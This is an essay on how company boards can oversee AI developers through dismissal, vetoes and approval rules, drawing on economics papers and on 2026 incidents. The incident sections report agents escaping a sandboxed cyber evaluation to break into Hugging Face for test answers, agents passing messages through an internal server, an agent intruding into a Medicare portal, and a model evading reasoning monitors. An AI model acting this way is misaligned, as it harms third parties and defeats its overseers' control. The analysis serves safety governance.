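Over 100 launches like this, executives would gain 1,000, outsiders would lose about 2,000 and the board would fire about two executives. The board could not do better by being stricter, because it already fires every executive whose launch causes harm.

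The executive would hold back only if dismissal meant losing more than 500. A contract could increase this loss by making a dismissed executive forfeit shares. If those shares were worth 450 to the executive, the total loss would be 550 and the expected penalty 11, just enough to prevent the launch. But this works only if the harm becomes known while the company can still take the shares back.

The expected penalty also depends on how likely the executive thinks harm is. For an executive who thinks the chance is 0.2%, the expected penalty is 0.2, or 1.1 with the shares included. Punishing harm therefore has the least effect on executives who underestimate the danger.

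### From courts to boards

Economists have studied the same choice for courts, which penalise harm after it happens, and regulators, who set rules in advance. In a paper published in a law journal the following year, Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations:

- whether the people running a risky activity know more about it than the authorities do;
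- whether they could pay for all the harm they might cause;
- whether they might escape a lawsuit;
- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell concluded that liability (having to pay for harm) should mainly govern the typical accident handled by the courts, but that activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct constraints. A company's board can act as a court, with dismissal in place of damages, or as a regulator.

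Liability works well when the person creating a risk understands it best, because that person also chooses the precautions. This favours relying on dismissal, since an executive usually knows far more about a model than the directors do. But directors can reduce this gap in knowledge more easily than a regulator can, because they are entitled to see the company's records and can hire experts to read them. With a new kind of model, the executive may not understand the danger well either.

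A company with assets of 100 has little more reason to prevent an accident that costs 1,000 than one that costs 100, because it can lose only 100 either way. An executive who can lose only a job is in the same position. Dismissal is a cruder penalty than damages, though, because the executive loses the same job whether the harm is 200 or 20,000, and the victims receive nothing. But a court may also make the company pay, and an executive who owns shares will bear a little of that cost.

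Just as people who cause harm can escape a lawsuit if nobody traces it to them, an executive can escape dismissal if the harm appears after they have left or if nobody connects it to the model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had attacked a German wiki, but only after Reuters had reported the attack. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

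A board can dismiss someone even if no victim has sued and the evidence wouldn't satisfy a judge, and it doesn't face a time limit like the one that defeated Musk's lawsuit. But directors who approved a decision or ignored a warning may prefer not to investigate it, while a judge normally has no personal stake.

Penalties imposed afterwards can have lower administrative costs than checks in advance, because a court acts only when somebody sues, while a regulator must also check people who never cause an accident. The threat of dismissal also costs little to maintain, but if a board carries it out, the company can lose much of its staff and funding. Checking a few major releases a year would cost little by comparison, although checking every small change to a safeguard would be impractical. For a major release that could do irreparable harm, the main reason to rely on a penalty afterwards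 is therefore that the executive knows more than the board.

### Dismissal for a skipped test

A board can act before any harm occurs. Suppose the executive in the example gains 10 by skipping a test that would have removed the 2% risk, and the directors announce that they will dismiss anyone who skips it, even if nothing goes wrong. The executive would still lose 100 if dismissed, and so runs the test if the chance of being caught and fired is above 10%. If the board dismissed executives only after harm occurred, that chance could never exceed 2%.

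| What the board punishes | Chance of dismissal after skipping the test | Expected penalty | What the executive does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm, every time it occurs | 2% | 2 | Launches without the test |
| A skipped test, with half discovered and 10% of discoveries punished | 5% | 5 | Launches without the test |
| A skipped test, with half discovered and 30% of discoveries punished | 15% | 15 | Runs the test |

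The board in the last row misses half the skipped tests and forgives most of those it finds, but it still deters the executive, which a perfectly strict board that punishes only harm does not do. The expected penalty also doesn't depend on the executive's opinion of the danger, so someone who thinks the risk is 0.2% still faces an expected penalty of 15 for skipping the test.

Punishing an executive for skipping a test is still ex-post accountability, because the executive has already acted. But like a speeding fine, the punishment can be imposed even if no one has been harmed.

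Accident law usually imposes liability only after harm has occurred. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives created by its two main rules. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they were careless. A board that copied the negligence rule would dismiss the executive only if the test was skipped and harm followed. The expected penalty would still be 2, so examining conduct helps only if the board would also act when no harm has occurred.

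The directors do have to choose the right test. A new model may be dangerous in a way that no existing test covers, and an executive who worries only about breaking the rule has no reason to look for other dangers. A rule can also require a test that isn't worth the delay. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm, a test whose delay causes a loss of 10 units prevents an expected harm of only 1 unit.

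A board would also find it harder to fire an executive when nothing has gone wrong. Staff would see a popular chief executive dismissed after a successful launch, and might react as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. A smaller penalty could then deter more, because the board would be more likely to impose it. Suppose an executive gains 10 by skipping a test and the board discovers half of skipped tests. If the board withholds a bonus worth 30 in 80% of the cases it discovers, the expected penalty is 12, which exceeds the gain. If it instead fires the executive, a loss worth 100, in 10% of those cases, the expected penalty is only 5.

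Directors can also combine a fixed rule with a penalty for poor judgement. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argued that negligence law alone produces the wrong amount of precaution when people are uncertain, for example about how much care a court will require. They argued that a safety standard set in advance can correct this. The best standard is lower than it would be if it were the only control on the risk. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) completed the argument in a comment with the same title.

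By analogy, directors who think most models need ten weeks of testing could require six and say they will judge the executive on whether a given model needed more. The six-week minimum would restrain an executive who expected the board to be lenient. The threat of dismissal would give the executive a reason to keep testing a model with worrying results, without making every harmless model wait ten weeks.

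*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* makes a related case for combining liability with regulation when money cannot fully compensate the victim, as with death or serious injury. That case applies even more strongly to dismissing an executive, which compensates nobody. But the paper's argument concerns people who can affect their own exposure to a risk, whereas hospital patients can do little to protect themselves from someone who uses an AI model to break into the hospital's computers.

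### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they escaped and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several earlier warnings. In May, agents started leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant to supply software packages. By 26 May they had used the server to reach the internet, and around then an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to agents in the cyber evaluation using the server as a message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

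The agents' activity knocked out the server on 4 July. OpenAI's staff found that somebody had gained administrator access, so they took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

The next day the agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not discover any of this until after 19 July, when the agents' activity inside its own systems set off another alert. Responders began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after that alert.

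On 20 July OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, informed Hugging Face and blocked the test completely. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It paused other training in August.

The on-call staff had the best chance to stop the agents early, on 27 June. No board could have made that decision for them. A chief executive's fear of being fired would have affected it only indirectly, through how the company trained the staff and what it told them to do when unsure.

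But at least one important decision, whether to monitor these evaluations, could have been made slowly. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied them here. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the version in use by late August would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had improved that version with hindsight, so the one available in July might have done worse. Still, directors could have required monitoring months earlier, or told the chief executive that they would treat its absence as a serious failure.

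OpenAI has since changed its instructions for the most severe alerts. Responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A board cannot meet, hear the evidence and vote that quickly, but it can approve such an instruction in advance and dismiss an executive who lets staff ignore it.

### When the directors learned of it

OpenAI does not appear to have published when it told its directors about the attack. Its technical report describes regular updates to "executive leadership" during the response and names the Safety and Security Committee as the board-level overseer. On 24 July, five days after the alert, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting a review overseen by the committee. So at least some directors were probably involved by then, and they may have known sooner.

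There is also no public sign that directors heard about the warnings in May and June. It would be surprising if they had, because even the leaders handling the incident in early July did not realise what the message board meant.

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, has a right to information that the company's board receives about safety decisions, according to Fortune (2025). That right would not have helped him if nobody had told the company's board either.

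### Twelve weeks before an email

OpenAI took much longer to disclose another intrusion. Early on 19 June, Australian time, one of its agents broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent had been researching medical spending, and it obtained both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

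According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there did not see the message until the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

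OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it. A threat of dismissal could have given executives a reason to search past runs sooner, but it could have shortened the reporting delay more directly, because by then the company knew what had happened and only had to report it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

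The public accounts do not appear to show when OpenAI's directors learned of this intrusion either. If they heard only in September, they could not have pressed the executives to tell Australia in August.

### How long a board needs

A board can meet within hours if its directors are available. OpenAI's directors announced Altman's dismissal in 2023 the day after signing the document. They could move that fast partly because they skipped an investigation. The table compares the two incidents with how long companies have taken to investigate or replace an executive.

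| Interval | Length |
| --- | --- |
| From the agents' return to the internet to the break-in at Hugging Face | 3 days |
| From the break-in to the alert at OpenAI | 8 days |
| From that alert to the first halted test runs | 5½ hours |
| From that alert to OpenAI's technical report | 38 days |
| From the Medicare intrusion to OpenAI's record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From OpenAI's record of the intrusion to its email | At least 29 days |
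| From the resignation of Uber's chief executive to his successor's arrival | About 2 months |
| From the suspension of Market Basket's chief executive to his dismissal | 104 days |

Even after the 38 days that OpenAI needed for its technical report, a board might not have enough information to judge an executive. The company also commissioned an independent study from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That excluded the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue and the response after 19 July. Directors deciding whether to dismiss someone would have needed to know why the staff let the evaluation continue and who had told them what to do.

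Boeing's directors took longer than any of these intervals, 420 days from the first 737 MAX crash.

A board can act sooner by suspending the executive before it investigates, as Market Basket's did, so that the executive makes no more decisions in the meantime. But somebody still has to order the agents to stop, and this could be harder if the suspended executive normally gave such orders. For an incident that lasts days, the power to dismiss mainly affects how well the company prepares and how it behaves next time.

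### When there may be no next time

Most safety decisions are repeated, so a penalty that comes too late to affect one can still improve the next. At the Australian hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI had reported a more recent hack to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI had waited at least 29 days to report the Medicare intrusion. Australia's prime minister made the earlier breaches public between the two reports, and there is no evidence that fear of the directors contributed to the faster response. Still, the improvement suggests that executives can respond quickly to criticism of an earlier mistake.

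A late dismissal could still prevent a lot of harm. Suppose a careless executive launches four models a year, each with a 2% chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 80 units a year. The board takes a year to dismiss the executive, and a careful successor cuts the risk to 0.2% per launch, which lowers the expected harm to 8 units a year. Over five years the expected harm is 112 units, compared with 400 if the board had never acted.

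This calculation assumes that the company and its victims recover from each accident. They largely did in the two 2026 incidents. OpenAI could rebuild its servers and Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, although nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen code. If a single accident could be catastrophic and permanent, the chance that it happens before the board acts matters more than the average over five years. If the board takes a year to act, that chance is about 8% with four launches in that year and about 22% with a launch every month.

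In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Paul Christiano (2026), the newest member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI. He put the risk at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and stressed that these estimates were subjective. They are not limited to one launch or to OpenAI.

Christiano also thinks that once AI systems can do all AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than almost a decade has brought so far. A board that took 104 days to replace a chief executive would use more than half of that period. Christiano is very unsure when such automation will arrive, and says it could easily take from several months to several years.

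An executive has a personal reason to avoid a disaster on that scale, since it could kill them too. In the original example, an executive who values staying alive at 1,000 and believes there is a 2% chance of dying expects a loss of 20 and doesn't launch, while one who puts the chance at 0.2% expects a loss of 2 and launches. The threat of dismissal after the disaster adds no further deterrent, because there may be no board left to carry it out.

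Directors can, however, punish carelessness that they discover before it causes irreversible harm. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". A board that investigates such an incident may find that executives left dangerous tests unmonitored or ignored staff who raised concerns, and it can dismiss them while the damage is still small. But it would have to act on evidence from an incident that the company had already contained, and executives could plausibly say they had learned their lesson.

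## Boards that approve, delay or reverse decisions themselves

Directors who refuse to let a company release a model can prevent the harm without firing anyone. Refusing a release can also do less damage than firing the chief executive, which makes it a more credible threat. In the earlier example, replacing the chief executive did 40 units of damage, so directors could not credibly threaten dismissal over a decision that would do 30. If a two-month delay does 5 units of damage, they can credibly threaten to refuse any release they expect to do more than that. The chief executive also keeps the job, so staff have no departing leader to follow to a rival.

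A veto still depends on some of the same conditions as dismissal. Directors have to care about safety and hear of the decision, but for a veto they have to hear of it before it takes effect. They also have to keep refusing, because an executive who loses a vote can bring the same model back a week later with one more test result, and tired directors may eventually give in.

### How OpenAI's directors gained the power to stop a release

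OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the board its first explicit right over safety decisions in December 2023, weeks after Altman's return. Under the framework, a technical team sent regular reports to a Safety Advisory Group of company staff. Leadership made the decisions, and the board could reverse them.

In May 2024 OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). According to OpenAI, Altman was one of its first members, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. The committee started with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. It then became an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, as OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices*. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* lists the other members in September 2024 as Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone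 and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns.

The October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general went further by letting the committee require changes to safety procedures and halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker explains. Executives therefore can't overcome the committee's objection just by showing that the model passed its tests.

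The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still appears to be in force. It leaves every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The same person appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without them; OpenAI specified that the group cannot "filibuster". The SSC can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. Because this version predates the October 2025 restructuring, it doesn't distinguish between the Foundation's board and the company's.

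OpenAI's directors formally have nearly every power a board could want over a release, but no release requires their vote, so a model goes out unless they act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a safety review at each stage from training to release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). This wording leaves open how often the directors see a determination before it takes effect.

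### Training and internal use

The directors' rights are clearest for releases, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The table shows how the framework and the directors' powers apply to three kinds of decision.

| Decision | What the framework requires | What the directors can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a model | Adequate safeguards if it reaches the High threshold | The SSC can delay or halt it; the board can reverse it |
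| Using a model inside the company | A review of agents that substantially advance the frontier; safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale use of a model with High cyber capability | The SSC can review it and require safer procedures; the board can reverse it |
| Training a model | Security controls at the High threshold; further safeguards at the Critical threshold | The same as for internal use |

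The SSC could argue that its right to require safer procedures lets it suspend a training run until the company installs better monitoring. An executive could reply that the California agreement mentions halting releases but not training. The full board doesn't face this objection, because Delaware law lets it direct the whole business.

The framework also covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than that, although the same weaknesses could contribute to something much worse. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But OpenAI applies it to released models, and to internal use only "in some cases" where a model might get around human oversight.

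Since the attack, OpenAI has added its own rules for earlier stages. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra, employees cannot use such a model until it passes an evaluation of whether it behaves as intended. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes proposals from late September for reinforcement learning, including tamper-proof records and alerts that automatically pause a training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules.

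### Who made the decisions of 2026

OpenAI slowed or stopped its own work several times in 2026, so its directors had real opportunities to use their powers. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Altman nevertheless said that OpenAI was working to make the model generally available, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). The assessment was still preliminary, and a public promise like this makes it harder for the directors to refuse to release the model later.

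On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned run (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Ten days later it restarted a large run it had paused. On 1 September OpenAI classed the model as Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and it released the model on 3 September.

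Another pause came after a model in training exploited a badly configured network service to reach the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November post. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Decision | Who publicly explained it |
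| --- | --- |
| Pausing and holding back training in August | Amelia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist |
| Restarting the large run | The company, without naming anyone |
| Releasing GPT-6 Astra | The company, without naming anyone |
| Stopping training for 11 days in September | The company, without naming anyone |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems |

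The people in the table explained the decisions but may not have made them. Glaese told reporters that researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. In *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, Beaumont attributes the decision on GPT-6.1 to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Under the framework, Altman or someone he designated had the final say on each release.

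OpenAI did not mention the SSC in its posts about the August pause or Astra's classification and release. The committee may have acted privately, for example by telling Altman that it would delay Astra unless the safeguards improved. A veto, like the power to fire executives, can influence their decisions without being used if they expect that it would be. But there is no public evidence that this happened, so credit for these pauses should go to OpenAI's executives and researchers.

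The pauses are evidence that executives will sometimes delay a valuable model without an order from the directors. The executives gave up weeks of training and held back a finished product. But they did so after their agents had attacked another company and while the public was learning of other escapes, so it is hard to know what they would have chosen without those incidents and the publicity.

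The directors could not have made all of these decisions, because some had to be made quickly. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. ITHome reports that a new "control room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

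A board has more time to decide on a restart than on an emergency stop. Once the work has stopped, the danger is under control and the company can collect evidence, so the directors can meet before anyone resumes. Beaumont quotes OpenAI saying that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Eleven days would have been long enough for several meetings. A board could let any engineer on call stop a run but require its own committee to approve restarting the largest runs.

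### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the directors approve the safety rules and executives apply them. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or release. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The February 2026 rewrite does not appear to have moved decisions about individual models to the directors. Kevin Frazier found no explicit requirement for board approval in the prospectus, which is consistent with this.

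In the first version of the rules, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause when its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. By Parallax's account, the rewrite limits that promise to times when Anthropic is in the lead. The board's right to approve the rules therefore didn't keep them strict. Directors can loosen a rule as easily as they adopted it, and they may be most tempted to do so when it starts to cost money.

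OpenAI's framework also has a provision for competition, but with tighter conditions. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more cautious than the rival. A director could ask for evidence that each condition is met, which is harder to do with a general feeling that the company is behind.

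Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no comparable independent board. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils of company staff review plans for dangerous capabilities, and a model that reaches certain thresholds can be generally released only after a "corporate governance body" accepts the safety case. This default is safer than OpenAI's because the release waits for approval, but the people who can refuse approval answer to the same management as the people who want to launch.

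### Why directors approve what they are shown

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole explained in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) how someone with the full right to make decisions can end up making almost none of them. In their model, a principal (here the board) and an agent (the chief executive) choose one project from several. Each would benefit most from a particular project, but at first neither can tell which project is which, and at least one would be terrible for both. Both can put effort into learning which is which.

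If the board learns what the projects are worth, it picks the one it prefers. If only the executive learns this, the executive recommends a project and the board accepts. Accepting is reasonable because the executive would not recommend a project that was terrible for both of them, and there is some chance that the recommended project also suits the board.

Let E be the chance that the board becomes informed, e the chance that the executive does, B the value to the board of its favourite project, and a the chance that the executive's favourite is just as good for the board. Leaving out the cost of becoming informed, the board can expect

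E × B + (1 − E) × e × a × B.

The executive's choice prevails with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the board's chance of understanding a release for itself and e is the executive's. If part-time directors have a 10% chance and the executive has a 90% chance, the executive effectively decides 81% of the time, even though the board holds all the formal authority.

In this model, closer supervision also weakens the executive's incentive to learn more. The reward for learning more is proportional to 1 − E, because the effort is wasted when the board is informed and overrules the recommendation. If E rises from 10% to 50%, that reward falls by almost half. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a principal may sometimes do better by giving up formal authority, since the agent will then work harder to find good projects. At an AI developer, an executive who expects the directors to interfere might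 put less effort into investigating an AI model, though that seems a minor worry if the directors can require the tests.

The model also assumes that the board merely gains nothing when the executive's preferred option doesn't suit it, so agreeing is always better than doing nothing. A dangerous release can do harm, and the greater that potential harm, the more confident the board should be in the executive's judgement before approving on trust. Suppose a sound release is worth 10 to the board's mission and a reckless one does it 90 worth of harm. Directors who know nothing about the AI system should then approve its release only if they are more than 90% confident in the executive's judgement. At 95% confidence the expected value of approving is 5, while at 85% it is −5.

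The decision to release Astra shows how much the directors would have needed to understand. According to OpenAI, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was also better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and could sometimes evade those monitors when researchers asked it to sabotage a task. Fewer flags are weaker evidence of safety if monitors are more likely to miss misbehaviour. OpenAI published both findings and had other evidence that Astra behaved better, but a committee that saw only the drop in flags would have had little reason to ask questions.

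GPT-6.1 Astra posed a similar problem. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and keeping it from giving up too easily when a task gets difficult. An outsider can understand this trade-off but would struggle to say what the right balance is.

### Expert directors

Adding directors who can read the evidence themselves raises E. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. Christiano wrote that he hoped to provide expertise "in a critical moment". He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, but he believed OpenAI could lower it significantly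 if it rose to the occasion.

Christiano also said that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify from outside. He thinks developers can do a lot on their own, including slowing down when necessary. A director with these views is more likely than most to use a veto, but he has only one vote, and he joined after OpenAI had announced Astra's release.

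Expertise may not be enough to make a board cautious. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2007–2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. One explanation is that these directors understood the risks and thought them worthwhile for shareholders, who have less to lose than depositors and taxpayers when a bank fails. Expertise makes directors better at pursuing whatever goal they have. An AI researcher on a board may likewise be good at spotting a dangerous model and also eager to see it released.

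### Staff who report to the directors

Even an expert director has only a few days a month for board work, so directors need their own staff. The Federal Reserve requires large US banks to have a risk committee of the board with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. The bank's chief risk officer reports to this committee as well as to the chief executive.

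Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at US bank holding companies. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may be more likely to hire independent risk managers, so the study doesn't prove that the managers caused the difference. Still, the result is more encouraging than the one for expert directors.

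A bank can also satisfy the formal requirements and still fail. Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee but went without a chief risk officer for much of 2022. When its calculations showed that rising interest rates would hurt it, managers changed the assumptions. The bank collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's review found that management had not given the directors adequate information.

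OpenAI's committee can demand reports, but the people who write them work for the executives. OpenAI told Constantin (2026) that the researchers who assess the most dangerous capabilities report to Jain. The article, *OpenAI preparedness team*, also relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July and divided the work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. If the work is now spread across several teams, a director may have to combine partial accounts to see the overall risk.

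Besides hearing directly from the evaluators named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the committee could hire a small staff of its own. A few staff members with full access would probably help the directors more than another expert member would, because they could attend meetings where executives discuss a release weeks before asking the committee to approve it.

### Refusing by default

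If no major release can go ahead until the directors vote for it, the executives have to persuade them by sharing what they know, instead of leaving the directors to find it out. Executives with reassuring test results will want to show them. Directors will then suspect bad results when they are shown none, so executives with merely acceptable results have to show theirs too.

Requiring board approval for a launch works only if executives cannot invent or select the evidence. A request that reports 20 successful tests may omit five failures, so the directors need to choose the tests before they see any results. They also need enough time. If they receive 400 pages the night before a launch that Altman has already promised to customers, they will probably approve it, even if the rules make refusal the default.

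Blocking decisions unless the board approves them becomes less effective if the rule covers too many decisions. A committee that approves 200 minor updates a year will get used to saying yes and may miss an important one. Directors could vote only on a few decisions, such as the first release of a more capable model or the restart of a large training run after a serious incident, and set general rules for the rest.

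A board can also do harm by wrongly refusing a release. Astra could help defenders as well as attackers, and OpenAI's later GPT-6 Cyber helped researchers find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI released that model to a small group of vetted customers. A board can approve limited access like this first, then use what it learns to decide on wider release.

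### What governments add

Outside rules mostly require developers to have a process and disclose it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it does not require directors to approve a release. OpenAI's own rules for directors cover internal use less explicitly. A developer that violates its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, though a public finding of a violation could do more damage.

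Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to make somebody, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing the largest risks, and to provide adequate resources and information for that role. For EU purposes, OpenAI has given this role to the directors of its Irish subsidiary. OpenAI also sends them and the SSC important changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, but describes this as "for oversight", not for approval.

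The most useful part of the voluntary White House accord could be its outside auditor, who would give the board committee a source of information besides the executives. But no court can enforce the accord, and the committee does not have to approve anything.

The clearest outside veto so far has come from the US government. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users after an export control order, and the government lifted the restrictions after the company added safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). OpenAI also delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 after government requests and limited the model to vetted partners. Both companies survived withdrawing or postponing a major model, which weakens any claim that a board's refusal would be ruinous. But the government's concern was national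 security, so directors cannot count on the government to object to other dangers.

### A veto needs a penalty, and dismissal needs a rule

An executive who dislikes a veto can try to get around it, for example by releasing a new model as an "update" to an old one or expanding a limited trial to half a million people. Suppose an unauthorised launch is worth 10 to the executive and the directors have a 50% chance of discovering it. If they respond only by ordering a withdrawal, the executive keeps 6 of the 10, so the expected gain is 8 and the executive goes ahead. If the directors also fire the executive in 30% of the cases they discover, the expected penalty of 15 outweighs the gain.

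Without the power to remove executives, a board's veto is only advice. The board doesn't have to use that power often, but an executive who expects no consequence for ignoring the directors has no reason to seek their approval.

The threat of dismissal is also more credible when the directors have given a clear order. OpenAI's directors had trouble in 2023 partly because they accused Altman of a pattern of behaviour that employees could not check. If the directors could have shown that they had refused a launch in writing and that he had gone ahead the next morning, employees could have seen for themselves what he had done. A clear rule could therefore make the board more likely to act on what it discovers, without giving it any new legal power.

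Vague rules are much harder to enforce. Under the framework, when a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In April 2025 the company also expected to update the framework before it had such a model. It later classed Astra as Critical and released it, apparently without having published an update. This was not clearly a violation, because OpenAI had described Astra's safeguards in detail and had not promised to update the framework. But a director who thought the company had moved too fast would have struggled to name a rule that an executive had broken.

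Approving decisions can also make it harder for a board to fire the chief executive. If the directors vote for a release that goes badly, the chief executive can fairly point out that they agreed to it. The directors can protect themselves by requiring the chief executive to sign a statement with each request, listing every relevant test and its result, including the failures. If the statement turns out to be false, they can fire the chief executive for that without having to prove that the model was dangerous.
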